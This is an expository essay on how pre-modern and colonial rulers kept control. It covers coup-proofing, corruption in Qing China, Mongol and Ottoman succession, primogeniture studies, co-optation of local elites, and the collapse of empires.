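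The Ottoman janissaries, whom the sultans recruited from converted Christian boys, show how soldiers without local ties can acquire them. At first they could not marry while serving. During the sixteenth century the sultans relaxed this rule, and janissaries began to enrol their sons and run shops. The corps grew from about 13,000 men in the 1570s to more than 35,000 by 1609, and many of the new members were of little use in battle. The janissaries now had families, businesses and allies in Istanbul to protect.

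In 1622 the janissaries heard that Sultan Osman II planned to raise a new army in the provinces. They deposed him, and he was dead within days. Selim III created a new army, and the janissaries overthrew him in 1807. Mahmud II prepared for years before he attacked them. He promoted officers he trusted, won over the religious scholars and improved the artillery, which shelled the janissaries' barracks in June 1826. His soldiers killed several thousand of them. Two years later Russia attacked while the replacement army was still small and half-trained, and by 1829 Russian troops had reached Edirne, about 240 kilometres from the capital.

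### Officials who obeyed but stole

A governor without an army cannot take the throne, but he can still steal from the people he governs. Sng (2014) argues in *Size and dynastic decline* that such theft weakened Qing China because the empire was so large. Peasants revolt if taxes and theft together take too much of their income, so the emperor has to keep taxes low enough to leave room for theft. Officials far from the capital can steal more because they are harder to detect, so taxes there have to be lower. If peasants revolt once they lose more than 30 per cent of their income, and officials steal 5 per cent near the capital and 15 per cent far away, the emperor can safely take 25 per cent near the capital but only 15 per cent far away.

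Sng tested this in a 2011 draft of the paper, using records from around 1820. Land tax per person and the number of counties in a given area both fell with distance from Beijing, after allowing for population density. Distance from two former capitals, Kaifeng and Nanjing, had no clear effect on the number of counties, so the Qing probably had not just inherited the pattern. Sng also calculated that the government's revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 per cent of the population in 1685 but only 2.3 per cent in 1848. In his model, economic growth makes the problem worse because it gives officials more to steal.

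China had about 1,500 county magistrates, and Sng cites an estimate that each illegally collected about 30,000 taels of silver a year in the early nineteenth century, more than ten times his official income. That adds up to about 45 million taels a year, compared with about 40 million that reached the treasury.

Raising salaries enough to prevent this would have been expensive. In Sng's example, an official can extort $1,000 but has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught and losing both that money and his salary. Honesty pays better on average only if his salary is above $4,000, so it would cost the ruler less to tolerate the theft.

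Inflation is a simpler explanation for part of the fall in revenue. The government set most land taxes as fixed sums of silver and rarely changed them, so their real value fell as prices rose during the eighteenth century. Sng interprets this as the tax rate adjusting to corruption. But the court had promised in 1712 not to raise some taxes, and the record would look much the same if it had simply disliked raising them.

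The Qing emperors did get political loyalty in return for this weak administration. They finished crushing a revolt by their own generals in the south in 1681, and no official or general overthrew them in the next two centuries. But Taiping rebels, who rose up in 1850, defeated the regular army, so the court let provincial officials raise and pay their own armies. The most important of these officials, Zeng Guofan, took the rebel capital in 1864 and then disbanded most of his troops. Sng notes that the court never fully recovered the powers it had given to the provinces. In 1912 Yuan Shikai, who controlled the strongest modern army, negotiated the last emperor's abdication and became president.

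### What the remedies cost

Rulers have tried to make revolt less likely to succeed, less rewarding or more harshly punished. Most of these measures worked to some degree, but they usually weakened the army or left the ruler worse informed.

Rotating commanders and troops keeps a general from building a personal following. The founder of the Song dynasty understood the danger because he had been a general himself when his troops proclaimed him emperor in 960. The next year he invited his senior commanders to drink with him and persuaded them to give up their posts for land and money. His successors kept moving units between the capital and the frontier and placed civilians over generals, and no Song general took the throne. But rotation also meant that officers led men they hardly knew. This was one reason an army of more than a million could not defeat the much smaller Tangut state in the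 north-west in the 1040s. Another was that the Song lacked pasture for cavalry horses.

Dividing a command leaves each general with fewer troops. Severus split Syria into two provinces after its governor fought him for the throne. By his son's reign, no Roman governor had more than two legions. No governor could then handle a major invasion alone, so third-century emperors had to put several legions under one general again. Division also creates more people who might rebel. Splitting five commands into twenty-five makes a revolt less likely only if each commander becomes less than about a fifth as likely to rebel.

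Some rulers relied on men who could not easily rule in their own name. After An Lushan's revolt, Tang emperors put eunuchs in charge of the palace army, because a eunuch could not found a dynasty. But the eunuchs could still gain by controlling the emperor. They murdered at least one emperor in the 820s and chose most of those who followed. When another emperor approved a plot against them in 835, they killed more than a thousand people and kept control.

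Foreign guards have a mixed record for a similar reason. The caliphs of Baghdad recruited Turkish slave soldiers in the ninth century, and between 861 and 870 these men killed or deposed four caliphs, while the government lost control of Egypt and eastern Iran. The Varangian Guard, which Byzantine emperors filled with Scandinavians and later with Englishmen, served its rulers better. The Turks had become the caliph's main army, whereas the Varangians numbered only a few thousand. Other Byzantine troops far outnumbered them, so the guards could protect an emperor but had little chance of ruling without one.

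A ruler can also set one force to watch another, but Sng points out that the ruler then has to watch the new force himself. When Tiberius moved to Capri, Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, controlled much of the news that reached the emperor from Rome. Tiberius eventually had to appoint another commander in secret to arrest Sejanus.

Saddam Hussein kept the regular Iraqi army out of Baghdad, used the Republican Guard to balance it, and trusted only a smaller Special Republican Guard inside the city. No coup succeeded in his 24 years as president. But when the United States invaded in 2003, Baghdad fell in three weeks. Iraqi commanders needed permission to coordinate with neighbouring units, and many had sent Saddam false reports about their readiness because they were afraid to tell him the truth.

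Holding hostages gives a would-be rebel more to lose if his revolt fails. From the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, made the regional lords spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there permanently. The travel and the second household took a large part of each lord's income, which left less for soldiers. No lord overthrew the shogunate for more than two centuries, but Japan was poorly prepared when American warships arrived in 1853. In 1862 the shogunate reduced the visits and let the families go home, so that the lords could spend more on defending the coast. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu, bought modern weapons and in 1868 led the revolt that overthrew the shogunate.

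## Can an empire survive the death of its ruler? The Mongol case

Even a ruler who survives every plot eventually dies, and the men who obeyed him may not obey his heir. The Mongols are the standard example. They conquered most of the land between northern China and the Black Sea in about fifty years but never settled how to choose their next ruler. Within forty years of Genghis Khan's death, his grandsons were at war with one another and the empire had split into four.

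### How the Mongols conquered so quickly

In 1206 Chinggis Khan (often spelled Genghis) finished uniting the nomadic tribes of Mongolia. He broke up most of the tribes that had fought him, mixed their men into units of a hundred and a thousand, and put followers he trusted in command. Nearly every man could ride and shoot, and each took several horses on campaign, so his armies moved faster than anyone else's.

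The Mongols' neighbours were divided. Three states shared what is now China. The southern one, ruled by the Song dynasty, helped the Mongols destroy its northern rival in 1234, then became their next target. In 1219 Chinggis attacked the Khwarazmian Empire in Central Asia and Iran. Its ruler spread a large army among his cities, and the Mongols took them one at a time. Chinggis then annexed only the part beyond the Amu Darya river and withdrew from the rest, so he did not have to garrison all the land he had overrun.

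Like Qin in ancient China, the Mongols used each conquest to supply the next. Their cavalry could not breach walls, so they recruited people who could. *The Mongols and the Islamic World* (Jackson, 2017) describes the army that Chinggis's grandson Hülegü led into Iran and Iraq in the 1250s. It included a thousand Chinese operators of catapults and fire weapons, and it seems to have had a new type of catapult that needed ten to fifteen men instead of 250. Many Muslim rulers also sent troops, and the ruler of Mosul helped Hülegü take Baghdad in 1258.

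### Three elections

Any male descendant of Chinggis could become khan, and an assembly of princes and commanders chose which one. They were supposed to pick the wisest and most experienced man and the best war leader. The historian Joseph Fletcher called this "tanistry", after a similar custom among the Celts. It helped a people who lived by war, because the assembly could pass over a child or a fool. But reigning khans also tried to name their own heirs, and nobody had settled whether the khan's choice or the assembly's should prevail.

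Chinggis had four sons by his chief wife: Jochi, Chaghadai, Ögedei and Tolui. After Chinggis died in 1227, Tolui acted as regent for two years, and some princes wanted to keep him in power. The assembly chose Ögedei, whom most sources describe as his father's choice, and nobody fought over the succession.

Ögedei wanted a grandson to succeed him, but after he died in 1241 his widow, Töregene, governed as regent and worked to get the throne for her son Güyük. Jochi's son Batu, who had quarrelled with Güyük on campaign in Russia, delayed the election for years. Chinggis's youngest brother tried to seize the throne and was executed for it. Güyük became khan in 1246. Two years later he died while leading a large army west towards Batu, and his death prevented a civil war.

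Batu then arranged the election of Tolui's son Möngke, first at a thinly attended meeting in Central Asia and again in Mongolia in 1251. Ögedei's descendants protested that the princes had promised to keep the throne in their family, and Jackson thinks they were probably right. But they could not agree on a candidate. According to the usual account, they planned to surround Möngke's camp and kill him, but one of his armourers noticed weapons hidden in their wagons. Möngke executed many of his opponents, including the head of Chaghadai's family, and shared out their property.

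| Khan | Descent from Chinggis | Election | Time without a khan beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ögedei | Son | 1229 | 2 years |
| Güyük | Grandson, through Ögedei | 1246 | Nearly 5 years |
| Möngke | Grandson, through Tolui | 1251 | 3 years |
| Qubilai and Ariq Böke | Grandsons, through Tolui | 1260, by rival assemblies | Under 1 year |

In the 32 years between the deaths of Chinggis and Möngke, the empire had no khan for about ten. Regents kept the government going, but princes used these gaps to take over taxes and appointments that belonged to the khan.

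### The war of 1260–64 and the four khanates

Möngke died in 1259 while besieging a Song fortress. His brother Qubilai was fighting in China, and another brother, Ariq Böke, was in charge in Mongolia. Each held an assembly and had it elect him. A third brother, Hülegü, had just conquered much of Syria, but he withdrew with most of his army, and the Mamluks of Egypt defeated the small force he left behind. Hülegü later told the king of France that he had withdrawn because he ran out of grass and provisions. Jackson doubts this was the only reason, since Hülegü also had to watch his relatives.

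The most dangerous of them was Batu's brother Berke, who now headed Jochi's family and ruled the steppe north of the Black Sea and the Caspian. Berke was a Muslim, and Hülegü had executed the caliph of Baghdad, whom most Muslims recognised as the Prophet's successor. But Berke waited at least three years before fighting, so Jackson doubts that the execution was the main cause of the war. Jochi's family also claimed rich districts in Iran, and by one account Berke was entitled to a fifth of the revenue from the lands west of the Amu Darya. Three princes of the family died while serving in Hülegü's army, at least one by execution, and Hülegü's men attacked their troops. Once the war began, Hülegü and Berke each slaughtered the merchants who traded for the other.

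Rashid al-Din, a minister to Hülegü's descendants, wrote that Möngke had privately meant his brother Hülegü to keep Iran but had publicly ordered him to come home when he finished. Jackson finds this hard to believe. He thinks Hülegü took Iran for himself after Möngke died, and that Qubilai recognised him as its ruler because he needed allies against Ariq Böke.

Something similar happened in Central Asia, where Ariq Böke appointed a prince called Alughu to govern Chaghadai's lands and send him supplies. Once Alughu felt secure, he kept the supplies. Ariq Böke drove him out for a time, but most of Ariq Böke's own troops then deserted, and in 1264 he surrendered to Qubilai. Alughu kept Central Asia, probably with Qubilai's approval. Qubilai had become great khan partly by giving other princes powers that had belonged to the great khan.

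### What broke the empire

The simplest explanation is that the Mongols had no clear rule of succession. This accounts for the long gaps between reigns and the two elections of 1260, but not for why Ögedei's accession was peaceful under the same custom, or why Güyük marched against Batu when he was already khan.

Jackson puts more weight on how the family shared its conquests. The Mongols regarded the empire as the property of the whole dynasty, so each branch received pastures, troops and the income of particular towns, often next to those of its rivals. A prince who lost an election could go home to his own army. Chinggis's sons had grown up together, but their descendants had less and less in common. The number of claimants could also grow quickly. If every prince raises four sons, a founder has 16 grandsons and 64 great-grandsons who all have a claim.

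Distance made this worse, because a khan could not easily supervise a cousin who lived months away, and gathering the whole family for an assembly took a long time. In 1253 the friar William of Rubruck needed more than three months to travel from Batu's camp on the Volga to Möngke's in Mongolia.

The rulers also took on the interests of the countries they governed. Qubilai moved the capital from Mongolia to what is now Beijing, and in 1295 Hülegü's great-grandson Ghazan became a Muslim, as most of his subjects were. *The Mongol Imperial Space* describes how older local ideas of territory revived in China and Iran under Mongol rule. This is probably a better explanation of why the empire never reunited than of why it first split, because Hülegü had been in Iran only about four years when Möngke died.

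Möngke's death was a chance event, and if he had lived another thirty years, there would have been no double election in 1260. But Jochi's family would still have wanted its share of Iran, because the rival claims were part of the empire's structure.

### What survived the break-up

Mongol power survived the break-up. Qubilai completed the conquest of Song China in 1279, and his descendants ruled there until 1368. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Mongols* dates the end of Hülegü's line in Iran to 1353 and that of Chaghadai's line in Central Asia to 1678. The branches made a general peace in 1304 and reconnected their relay stations for messengers.

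In *The Chinggisid Crisis of the mid-fourteenth century*, Biran and Landa ask why most of these states collapsed or shrank between the 1330s and the 1390s. They consider climate change and the Black Death but conclude that the main cause was political. The Mongols had stopped expanding, which weakened the belief that Chinggis's family was specially fit to rule. Succession was also a problem in Iran, where the ruler Abu Sa'id died in 1335 without a son and rival commanders set up their own khans.

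Even so, these commanders usually looked for a descendant of Chinggis to put on the throne. *The Chinggisid Crisis* notes the importance of men who had married into the family. One of them was Timur, who built an empire from Central Asia to Syria in the late fourteenth century. He never called himself khan, and ruled in the name of descendants of Chinggis whom he controlled. *Eurasia after the Fall* points out that any court that ignored the family gave up a valuable source of legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has a right to be obeyed. A branch of Jochi's family ruled Crimea until Russia annexed it in 1783, more than five centuries after Chinggis died.

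The custom that every descendant could rule therefore helped the dynasty, because another prince was always available if one line died out, but it hurt the empire, because rebels could always find a prince to support.

### The heir's dilemma

When a king has not named an heir, his supporters expect a struggle when he dies, so they start preparing for it, and some may decide to strike first. Naming a single heir shows them whom to support, but it also gives the heir a reason to want the king dead. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem. It differs from the fear Caplan attributed to dictators, which was that their successors would abandon their beliefs.

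The economist Gordon Tullock argued that the best heir is much younger than the ruler. Suppose everyone expects to live to 65 and the king is 50. If his 25-year-old son waits, he will inherit at 40 and reign for 25 years. If he revolts now, he will either reign for 40 years or die. He does better to wait unless his chance of success is above 25 ÷ 40, or about 63 per cent. The king's 47-year-old brother would inherit at 62 and reign for three years, while a successful revolt now would give him 18. He gains by revolting if his chance of success is above 3 ÷ 18, or about 17 per cent.

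*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It compared primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, with election and with succession by the next brother. It counted a monarch as deposed if his own subjects overthrew or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Brother inherits |
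|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

At any given point in a reign, the risk of being deposed was 75 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. It was still 63 per cent lower after Kokkonen and Sundell allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Because it may be that only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture, they also compared each country only with itself. This comparison, which relies on the twelve countries that changed their succession rule, found a reduction of about 66 per cent. Fixed differences between countries cannot explain that result, but a king may still have changed the rule when he was unusually strong.

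Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to be deposed as those succeeded by sons. This fits Tullock's argument, but the causation partly runs the other way, because rebels who kill a king seldom let his son inherit.

In *Leader Succession and Civil War*, Kokkonen and Sundell studied 28 states over 800 years (abstract quoted in Opalo 2020, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*). They focused on kings who died naturally, because a murder may result from the same quarrel that leads to war. They found that civil war was much more likely after a succession, and that primogeniture reduced the risk.

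Primogeniture could give the throne to an infant. Henry VI of England became king in 1422 at nine months old, grew up to be a weak ruler, and lost the throne in a civil war. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and brother inheritance were better at producing adults who could lead an army. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in the others, but later they deposed fewer.

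States that used primogeniture also seem to have lasted longer. Of the 19 that used it throughout, ten still existed in 1800. Only one of the other nine had been conquered, and most of the nine had merged with another kingdom when one person inherited both thrones. None of the eleven states that never adopted primogeniture survived to 1800, and nine of them were conquered. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, with good reason. One of the eleven, the Byzantine Empire, lasted more than a thousand years. The Ottomans, who conquered Byzantium, Serbia and Bosnia, didn't use primogeniture either, and neither did the Mongols, who conquered Kiev.

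### How the Ottomans kept their empire whole

The Ottomans began with much the same custom as the Mongols. Any son of the sultan could succeed, and princes gained experience by governing provinces. But the winner killed his rivals instead of dividing the empire with them. Bayezid I had his brother put to death on the battlefield of Kosovo in 1389, within hours of their father's death. After Timur captured Bayezid in 1402, his sons fought one another for eleven years until one defeated the rest. Mehmed II, who took Constantinople in 1453, later wrote the practice into law, allowing a new sultan to execute his brothers for the sake of public order.

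This prevented a division like the Mongols', but it gave every prince a reason to fight, since losing meant death. It also made waiting more dangerous than Tullock's argument assumes, because a son who wanted the throne also had to fear his brothers. In 1512 Selim I forced his father to abdicate before one of Selim's brothers could take the throne. In 1553 Süleyman had his son Mustafa strangled, because the army admired Mustafa and Süleyman suspected a plot.

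In 1595 Mehmed III had nineteen brothers killed. When he died eight years later, his successor, Ahmed I, was thirteen and had no children. Ahmed spared his only surviving brother, since killing him would have left Ahmed as the dynasty's only male. From 1617 the throne usually went to the oldest man in the family, while the other princes lived under guard in the palace.

The change spared many lives and ended the wars between princes, but it did not make sultans safer. Soldiers and courtiers deposed six of the nine who came to the throne between 1617 and 1703. The princes had no troops to rebel with, but a discontented army always had another adult prince nearby to put on the throne. Men who had spent years in confinement also came to the throne with no experience of government. The dynasty still nearly died out. Murad IV killed three of his brothers, and when he died in 1640 the only prince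 left was Ibrahim, whom many people thought insane.

### Short reigns and long-lived states

A state does not need long reigns to last. Madarász, Fazekas-Pongor and colleagues (2023), in *Survival and longevity of European rulers*, collected the reigns of European rulers since 1354. The median in southern Europe was 27 years, though this is somewhat too high because they left out rulers who died before 40. They treated popes and the doges of Venice separately because these men were already old when elected. A typical pope reigned for nine years and a typical doge for six. Yet the papacy still exists, and Venice remained a republic for about a thousand years.

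Venice held far more elections than the Mongols did and had much less trouble with them. From 1268 it chose its doge by an elaborate series of votes and lotteries, with set rules for who could vote and how many votes were enough. Venice also gave the doge little power, so there was less to fight over. The Church had rules too, but they did not always work. In 1378 the cardinals elected a pope, then turned against him and elected another, and the Church had at least two rival popes until 1417.

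Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. Half of all emperors had gone after ten years, three-quarters after twenty and seven-eighths after thirty. Each year, a reign had about a 6.7 per cent chance of ending. An emperor who had reigned for twenty years was as likely to last another ten as one who had just taken the throne.

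That is odd, because people become more likely to die as they age. An emperor's enemies may have become less dangerous as he established himself, roughly cancelling out the effect of ageing. Haywood and colleagues also found that an emperor's age when he took the throne made no difference to how long he reigned. Perhaps child emperors, who had the most years ahead of them, were also the easiest to remove.

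They conclude that even a society as stable as imperial China did not need stable rulers or guarantee them. In 1449 the Mongol leader Esen captured the Ming emperor in battle, expecting to bargain with the court for him. Within weeks the ministers in Beijing put the emperor's half-brother on the throne, and they defended the city. The captive was now of little value, so Esen sent him home the next year. The new emperor kept his brother locked up in a palace for more than six years. In 1457, when the new emperor fell ill without a living son, a group of officers and officials broke into the palace and put the old emperor back on the throne.

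## Why subjects and local elites obey, and what obedience costs

The Ming court could replace a captured emperor in 1449 partly because his subjects went on paying their taxes whoever was on the throne. No empire has had enough soldiers to collect taxes from everyone by force. Hopkins's *Economic Growth of the Roman Empire* puts the Roman army at about 300,000 men in the first century and fewer than 400,000 in the second. Most of them guarded the frontiers. When Judaea revolted in AD 66, Rome gathered about 60,000 men against it, some of them lent by allied kings, and still did not capture Jerusalem until 70. Rome could fight two or three such revolts at once, but if ten of its roughly forty provinces had stopped paying together, it could not have forced them to resume.

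### How a few officials governed millions

Around AD 200, the Roman Empire had about 350 senior officials in Rome, Italy and the provinces (Garnsey and Saller, *Government without Bureaucracy in the Roman Empire*). Its population in the mid-second century was an estimated 65 to 75 million (Scheidel 2007, *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*). In China, about 1,500 county magistrates (Sng) governed more than 300 million people by the early nineteenth century (Liu 2020, *Seeing like the Chinese imperial state*). The Indian Civil Service, which ran British India, never had more than 1,200 officers (Ewing, *Administering India*) and governed nearly 300 million people (*Dances with wolves, rains and red tape*, Times Higher Education).

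| Empire | Senior officials | Subjects | Subjects per official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, c. 200 | About 350 | 65–75 million | About 200,000 |
| Qing China, early 19th century | About 1,500 magistrates | More than 300 million | More than 200,000 |
| British India, c. 1900 | At most 1,200 | Nearly 300 million | About 250,000 |

These ratios count only the top officials. Liu counts all local government employees in sample regions of eighteenth-century China and finds one or two for every thousand people. Roman governors used thousands of borrowed soldiers and their own slaves as staff, and by 400 the empire employed more than 30,000 civilian officials, according to Scheidel.

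In the Roman and Chinese empires, people the ruler did not employ did much of the governing. More than 100,000 men sat on Roman city councils, which collected taxes from the surrounding districts. In China the gentry, educated families who stayed in their home counties, settled disputes and organised repairs to roads and dykes. Magistrates moved to a new county every few years, so they needed the gentry's local knowledge. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) argues that this kind of government depends on trust between the rotating officials and the local gentry.

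### The bargain with local elites

In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson asked how a handful of European governors had managed to control the societies of Africa and Asia. He answered that local people did much of the governing. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues explain in *Cooperation and Empire* that Robinson thought such collaboration helped to create, preserve and eventually end empires. Doyle argued similarly in *Empires* that the politics of the conquered society matter as much as the conqueror's strength.

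Scholars now often call the empire's side of this bargain co-optation, which means winning over local elites with office, income or status so that they govern for the empire. Suppose a province can yield 100 in tax. A local lord who knows every farm collects all of it, keeps 30 and sends 70 to the capital. Imperial officials who do not know the province would collect only 80 and cost 30 to employ, leaving the emperor 50, so he does better with the lord. The lord also does better if independence would force him to spend 75 of the 100 on soldiers to keep his neighbours out, leaving him only 25.

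Protection mattered as much as money in Hyderabad, a large state in southern India. Bührer and colleagues report that its ruler, the Nizam, agreed to cooperate with the British in the late eighteenth century on condition that they lend him troops against his Indian rivals.

Breaking such bargains turned some Indian elites against the British. Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, took over several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and annexed the rich kingdom of Awadh on the grounds that its king governed badly. In 1857 much of the Indian army in the north mutinied. The widow of the last ruler of Jhansi, one of the states Dalhousie had taken, joined the revolt, and so did many of the great landholders of Awadh. The Nizam and most other princes who still had their thrones stayed loyal. After crushing the revolt, the British promised to annex no more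 princely states.

### Why obedience can collapse quickly

Ordinary subjects got no office or income from the empire, yet most of them paid their taxes. The political scientist Margaret Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but know the ruler will punish those he catches not paying. In her 1988 book, she wrote that taxpayers must also believe that the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and that other people are paying too, because "no one prefers to be a 'sucker'" (quoted in Elemo's *Citizen Compliance*).

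The second belief makes obedience fragile. Suppose ten villages all pay their taxes. The first will stop if one other village stops, the second if two others stop, and so on up to the ninth. Then the tenth loses its harvest, gets no relief and refuses to pay. The first village stops in response, then the second, and soon nobody is paying. If the first village had tolerated one defaulter, only the tenth would have stopped. A tax inspector who visited before the harvest failed would have seen ten obedient villages in either case.

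Fear of punishment likewise weakens as more villages refuse to obey. If a ruler of ten villages has enough soldiers to punish two, a village that refuses alone is certain to be punished, but if all ten refuse, each has only a one in five chance of punishment.

Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes trust in a government from belief in its legitimacy. People who trust a government pay as long as it makes others pay, while those who also think it has a right to rule will pay even if others do not. If the third village in the example were loyal in this way, the refusals would stop after three villages. Levi also cites the economist Timur Kuran's point that a regime's legitimacy becomes visible only when people are already overthrowing it.

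Levi accepts that this is difficult to test, because much of the recent evidence comes from surveys that ask people whether they would pay. Military service is a better test because people give up much more by serving. In both world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers and French-speaking Canadians mostly did not. Levi attributes this partly to the federal government's broken promises about teaching in French. Many French speakers also doubted that the war was legitimate, and believed the government could consider conscription only if Canada was invaded.

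### Rome, Assyria and British India

Rome gave citizenship to leading men in its provinces. In western towns with a Roman charter, the magistrates became citizens, and in some towns all the councillors did, according to Garnsey and Saller. The Romans had learned that refusing citizenship was dangerous when their Italian allies went to war in 91 BC, largely to gain it. Men from the provinces later became emperors, including Trajan, whose family came from Spain, and Septimius Severus, who was born in what is now Libya.

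In 212 Severus's son Caracalla made nearly all free inhabitants citizens. Cassius Dio thought he just wanted more people to pay inheritance tax, from which non-citizens were exempt. Citizenship was worth less by then, because judges had begun to punish poor citizens almost as harshly as foreigners. Still, provincial notables had largely stopped seeking independence, although citizenship did not prevent revolts by Rome's own generals. When Postumus broke away with Gaul in 260, he called himself a Roman emperor. W. W. Norton's *Globalizing Empires* notes that the people of the eastern provinces still considered themselves Romans after the western empire had fallen, although most did not speak Latin.

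Assyrian kings relied much more on breaking up communities. The historian Bustenay Oded estimated that they deported about 4.5 million people over three centuries, though he relied on royal inscriptions whose figures are probably too high. Deported families usually travelled together and received land, but they lived among strangers and so depended on the Assyrian governor for protection. Deportation worked against Israel, which never revolted again as a kingdom, but Babylonia kept revolting despite repeated deportations and finally helped to destroy Assyria.

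The British let Indians hold thousands of junior posts but kept nearly all the senior ones for themselves. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to admit her subjects to office whatever their race. But applicants for the Indian Civil Service had to sit the examination in London, and Ewing notes that the service remained overwhelmingly British until the twentieth century. Surendranath Banerjea passed in 1869, but the government dismissed him five years later over a minor irregularity. He became a nationalist organiser and was twice president of the Indian National Congress. At its first meeting, in 1885, the Congress asked for examinations in India as well as in London, but the government did not hold them in India until 1922. By the 1940s about half the officers were Indian, but by then the Congress wanted independence.

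### Does ruling through local elites reduce resistance?

An empire can rule indirectly, by leaving local rulers in charge under its supervision, or directly, by replacing them with its own officials. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) proposes that indirect rule is more likely where the conquered society was already centralised, because the empire needs an established ruler to govern through.

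Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, tested this in colonial Africa by tracing which precolonial states kept their line of rulers. French rule ended seven in ten of these lines, about twice the British proportion. In eight British colonies, officials gave local rulers more power where centralised kingdoms had existed. Where no such kingdoms had existed, the British sometimes created chiefs. In south-eastern Nigeria these "warrant chiefs" owed their power mainly to a colonial decree, according to the African Economic History Network's summary of the study. In 1929 thousands of women there attacked the chiefs' courts because they feared a new tax, and troops and police killed about fifty of them.

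Comparing revolts under direct and indirect rule would be misleading, because rulers may choose direct rule in places where they already expect trouble. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) studied a case where which places came under direct rule was close to accidental. In 1940 Germany occupied northern France and left the south to a French government at Vichy. The line between them cut through districts that had been much alike, so Ferwerda and Miller compared municipalities just on either side of it. They found less resistance on the Vichy side and argued that groups with a share in government had less reason to fight.

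Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the line was not accidental, arguing that the Germans drew it to keep important railways, which the resistance later attacked. When they separated municipalities with a double-track railway from those without, neither group showed a statistically significant difference in resistance between the zones. The Germans had also occupied the south in November 1942, before most of the armed resistance began. The French case is therefore weak evidence that indirect rule keeps people quiet.

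Other research suggests that indirect rule is often temporary. If the emperor's officials learn to collect 95 from the province at a cost of 20, the emperor gets 75 without the lord and only 70 with him. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* finds this pattern among armed groups in eastern Congo, which first tax villages through chiefs and later collect more of the taxes themselves. The change can be dangerous, because the lord may rebel and the peasants may take advantage of the confusion. Garfias and Sellars show that in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Mexico, the Spanish crown found it easier to replace local elites where the population had fallen fastest, leaving fewer people to revolt and less for the elites to defend.

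Direct rule did not necessarily mean better government. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, Iyer (2010) found that areas once under direct British rule later had fewer schools, health centres and roads than areas ruled indirectly. Iyer used an annexation rule to adjust the comparison in case the British had chosen the best land to rule directly.

### Mass politics and decolonisation

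A chief or landlord is useful to an empire only while people follow him. In the twentieth century, newspapers, trade unions and political parties gave people other leaders. Colonial governments had also weakened their own allies by replacing chiefs with bureaucrats. Bührer and colleagues count this change as a main cause of decolonisation, because it left governments out of touch with their subjects.

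Adria Lawrence argues in a book on the French empire that nationalism was not an automatic response to foreign rule. Many of the empire's opponents first asked for equal rights within it. France made its colonial subjects citizens in 1946 but did not give them equal votes, and African trade unions soon demanded the same wages and family allowances as workers in France. Caracalla's grant of citizenship had cost the Roman treasury very little, because it brought no welfare payments and by then no vote that mattered. France would have had to pay for equal wages and benefits, and by the late 1950s many French politicians thought independence would be cheaper.

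Ruling by force had also come to require more soldiers. France sent more than 400,000 soldiers to Algeria to hold down about nine million Muslims, or one for every 22 people. Rome had managed with about one for every 175. By 1960 the French army had broken most of the rebel units inside the country, but the rebels still had an army across the border and wide support. In 1961 three-quarters of those who voted in a French referendum approved self-determination for Algeria, and Algeria became independent the next year.

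### Why Soviet rulers stopped using force

The Soviet Union used tanks to keep communist governments in power in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 it had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany alone, but Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting. The local authorities decided not to shoot. Much larger crowds marched in the following weeks, as one would expect if many people had been waiting to see what others did. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

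The Soviet leaders had also undermined their own claim to rule. Gorbachev allowed newspapers to write about Stalin's crimes, and in December 1989 the Soviet parliament condemned the secret agreement with Hitler that had assigned the Baltic states to Moscow's sphere. Soviet leaders then found it hard to explain why Lithuania should stay in the union. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed more than a dozen people in the Lithuanian capital, but Gorbachev denied giving the order and did not send them in again. In August hardliners who wanted to save the union attempted a coup and brought tanks into Moscow. Commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

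In March 1991 about 70 per cent of Ukrainian voters supported keeping a renewed Soviet Union, but in December more than 90 per cent voted for independence. The questions were different, but such a large swing within nine months fits Kuran's argument that the earlier support was shallower than it looked.

### When repression works

China's leaders, like East Germany's, faced huge protests in 1989. That June they sent the army into Beijing, where it killed hundreds of people and perhaps many more, and their party still governs in 2026. Rome put down the last great revolt in Judaea in 135, with enormous loss of life. In India the British used more than fifty battalions against the Quit India movement of 1942 and crushed it within months. These cases suggest that a ruler can do without much consent, at least for some decades, if he is willing to kill and his soldiers obey. Nicolae Ceaușescu of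 Romania was also willing to kill, but his army changed sides in December 1989, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

On this view, the European empires fell because war had left them unable to pay for repression. Britain ended the Second World War owing India more than £1 billion. Indian sailors mutinied in 1946, and the viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned London that Britain could not hold India much beyond early 1948. The Dutch gave up Indonesia in 1949 after the United States threatened to cut off aid.

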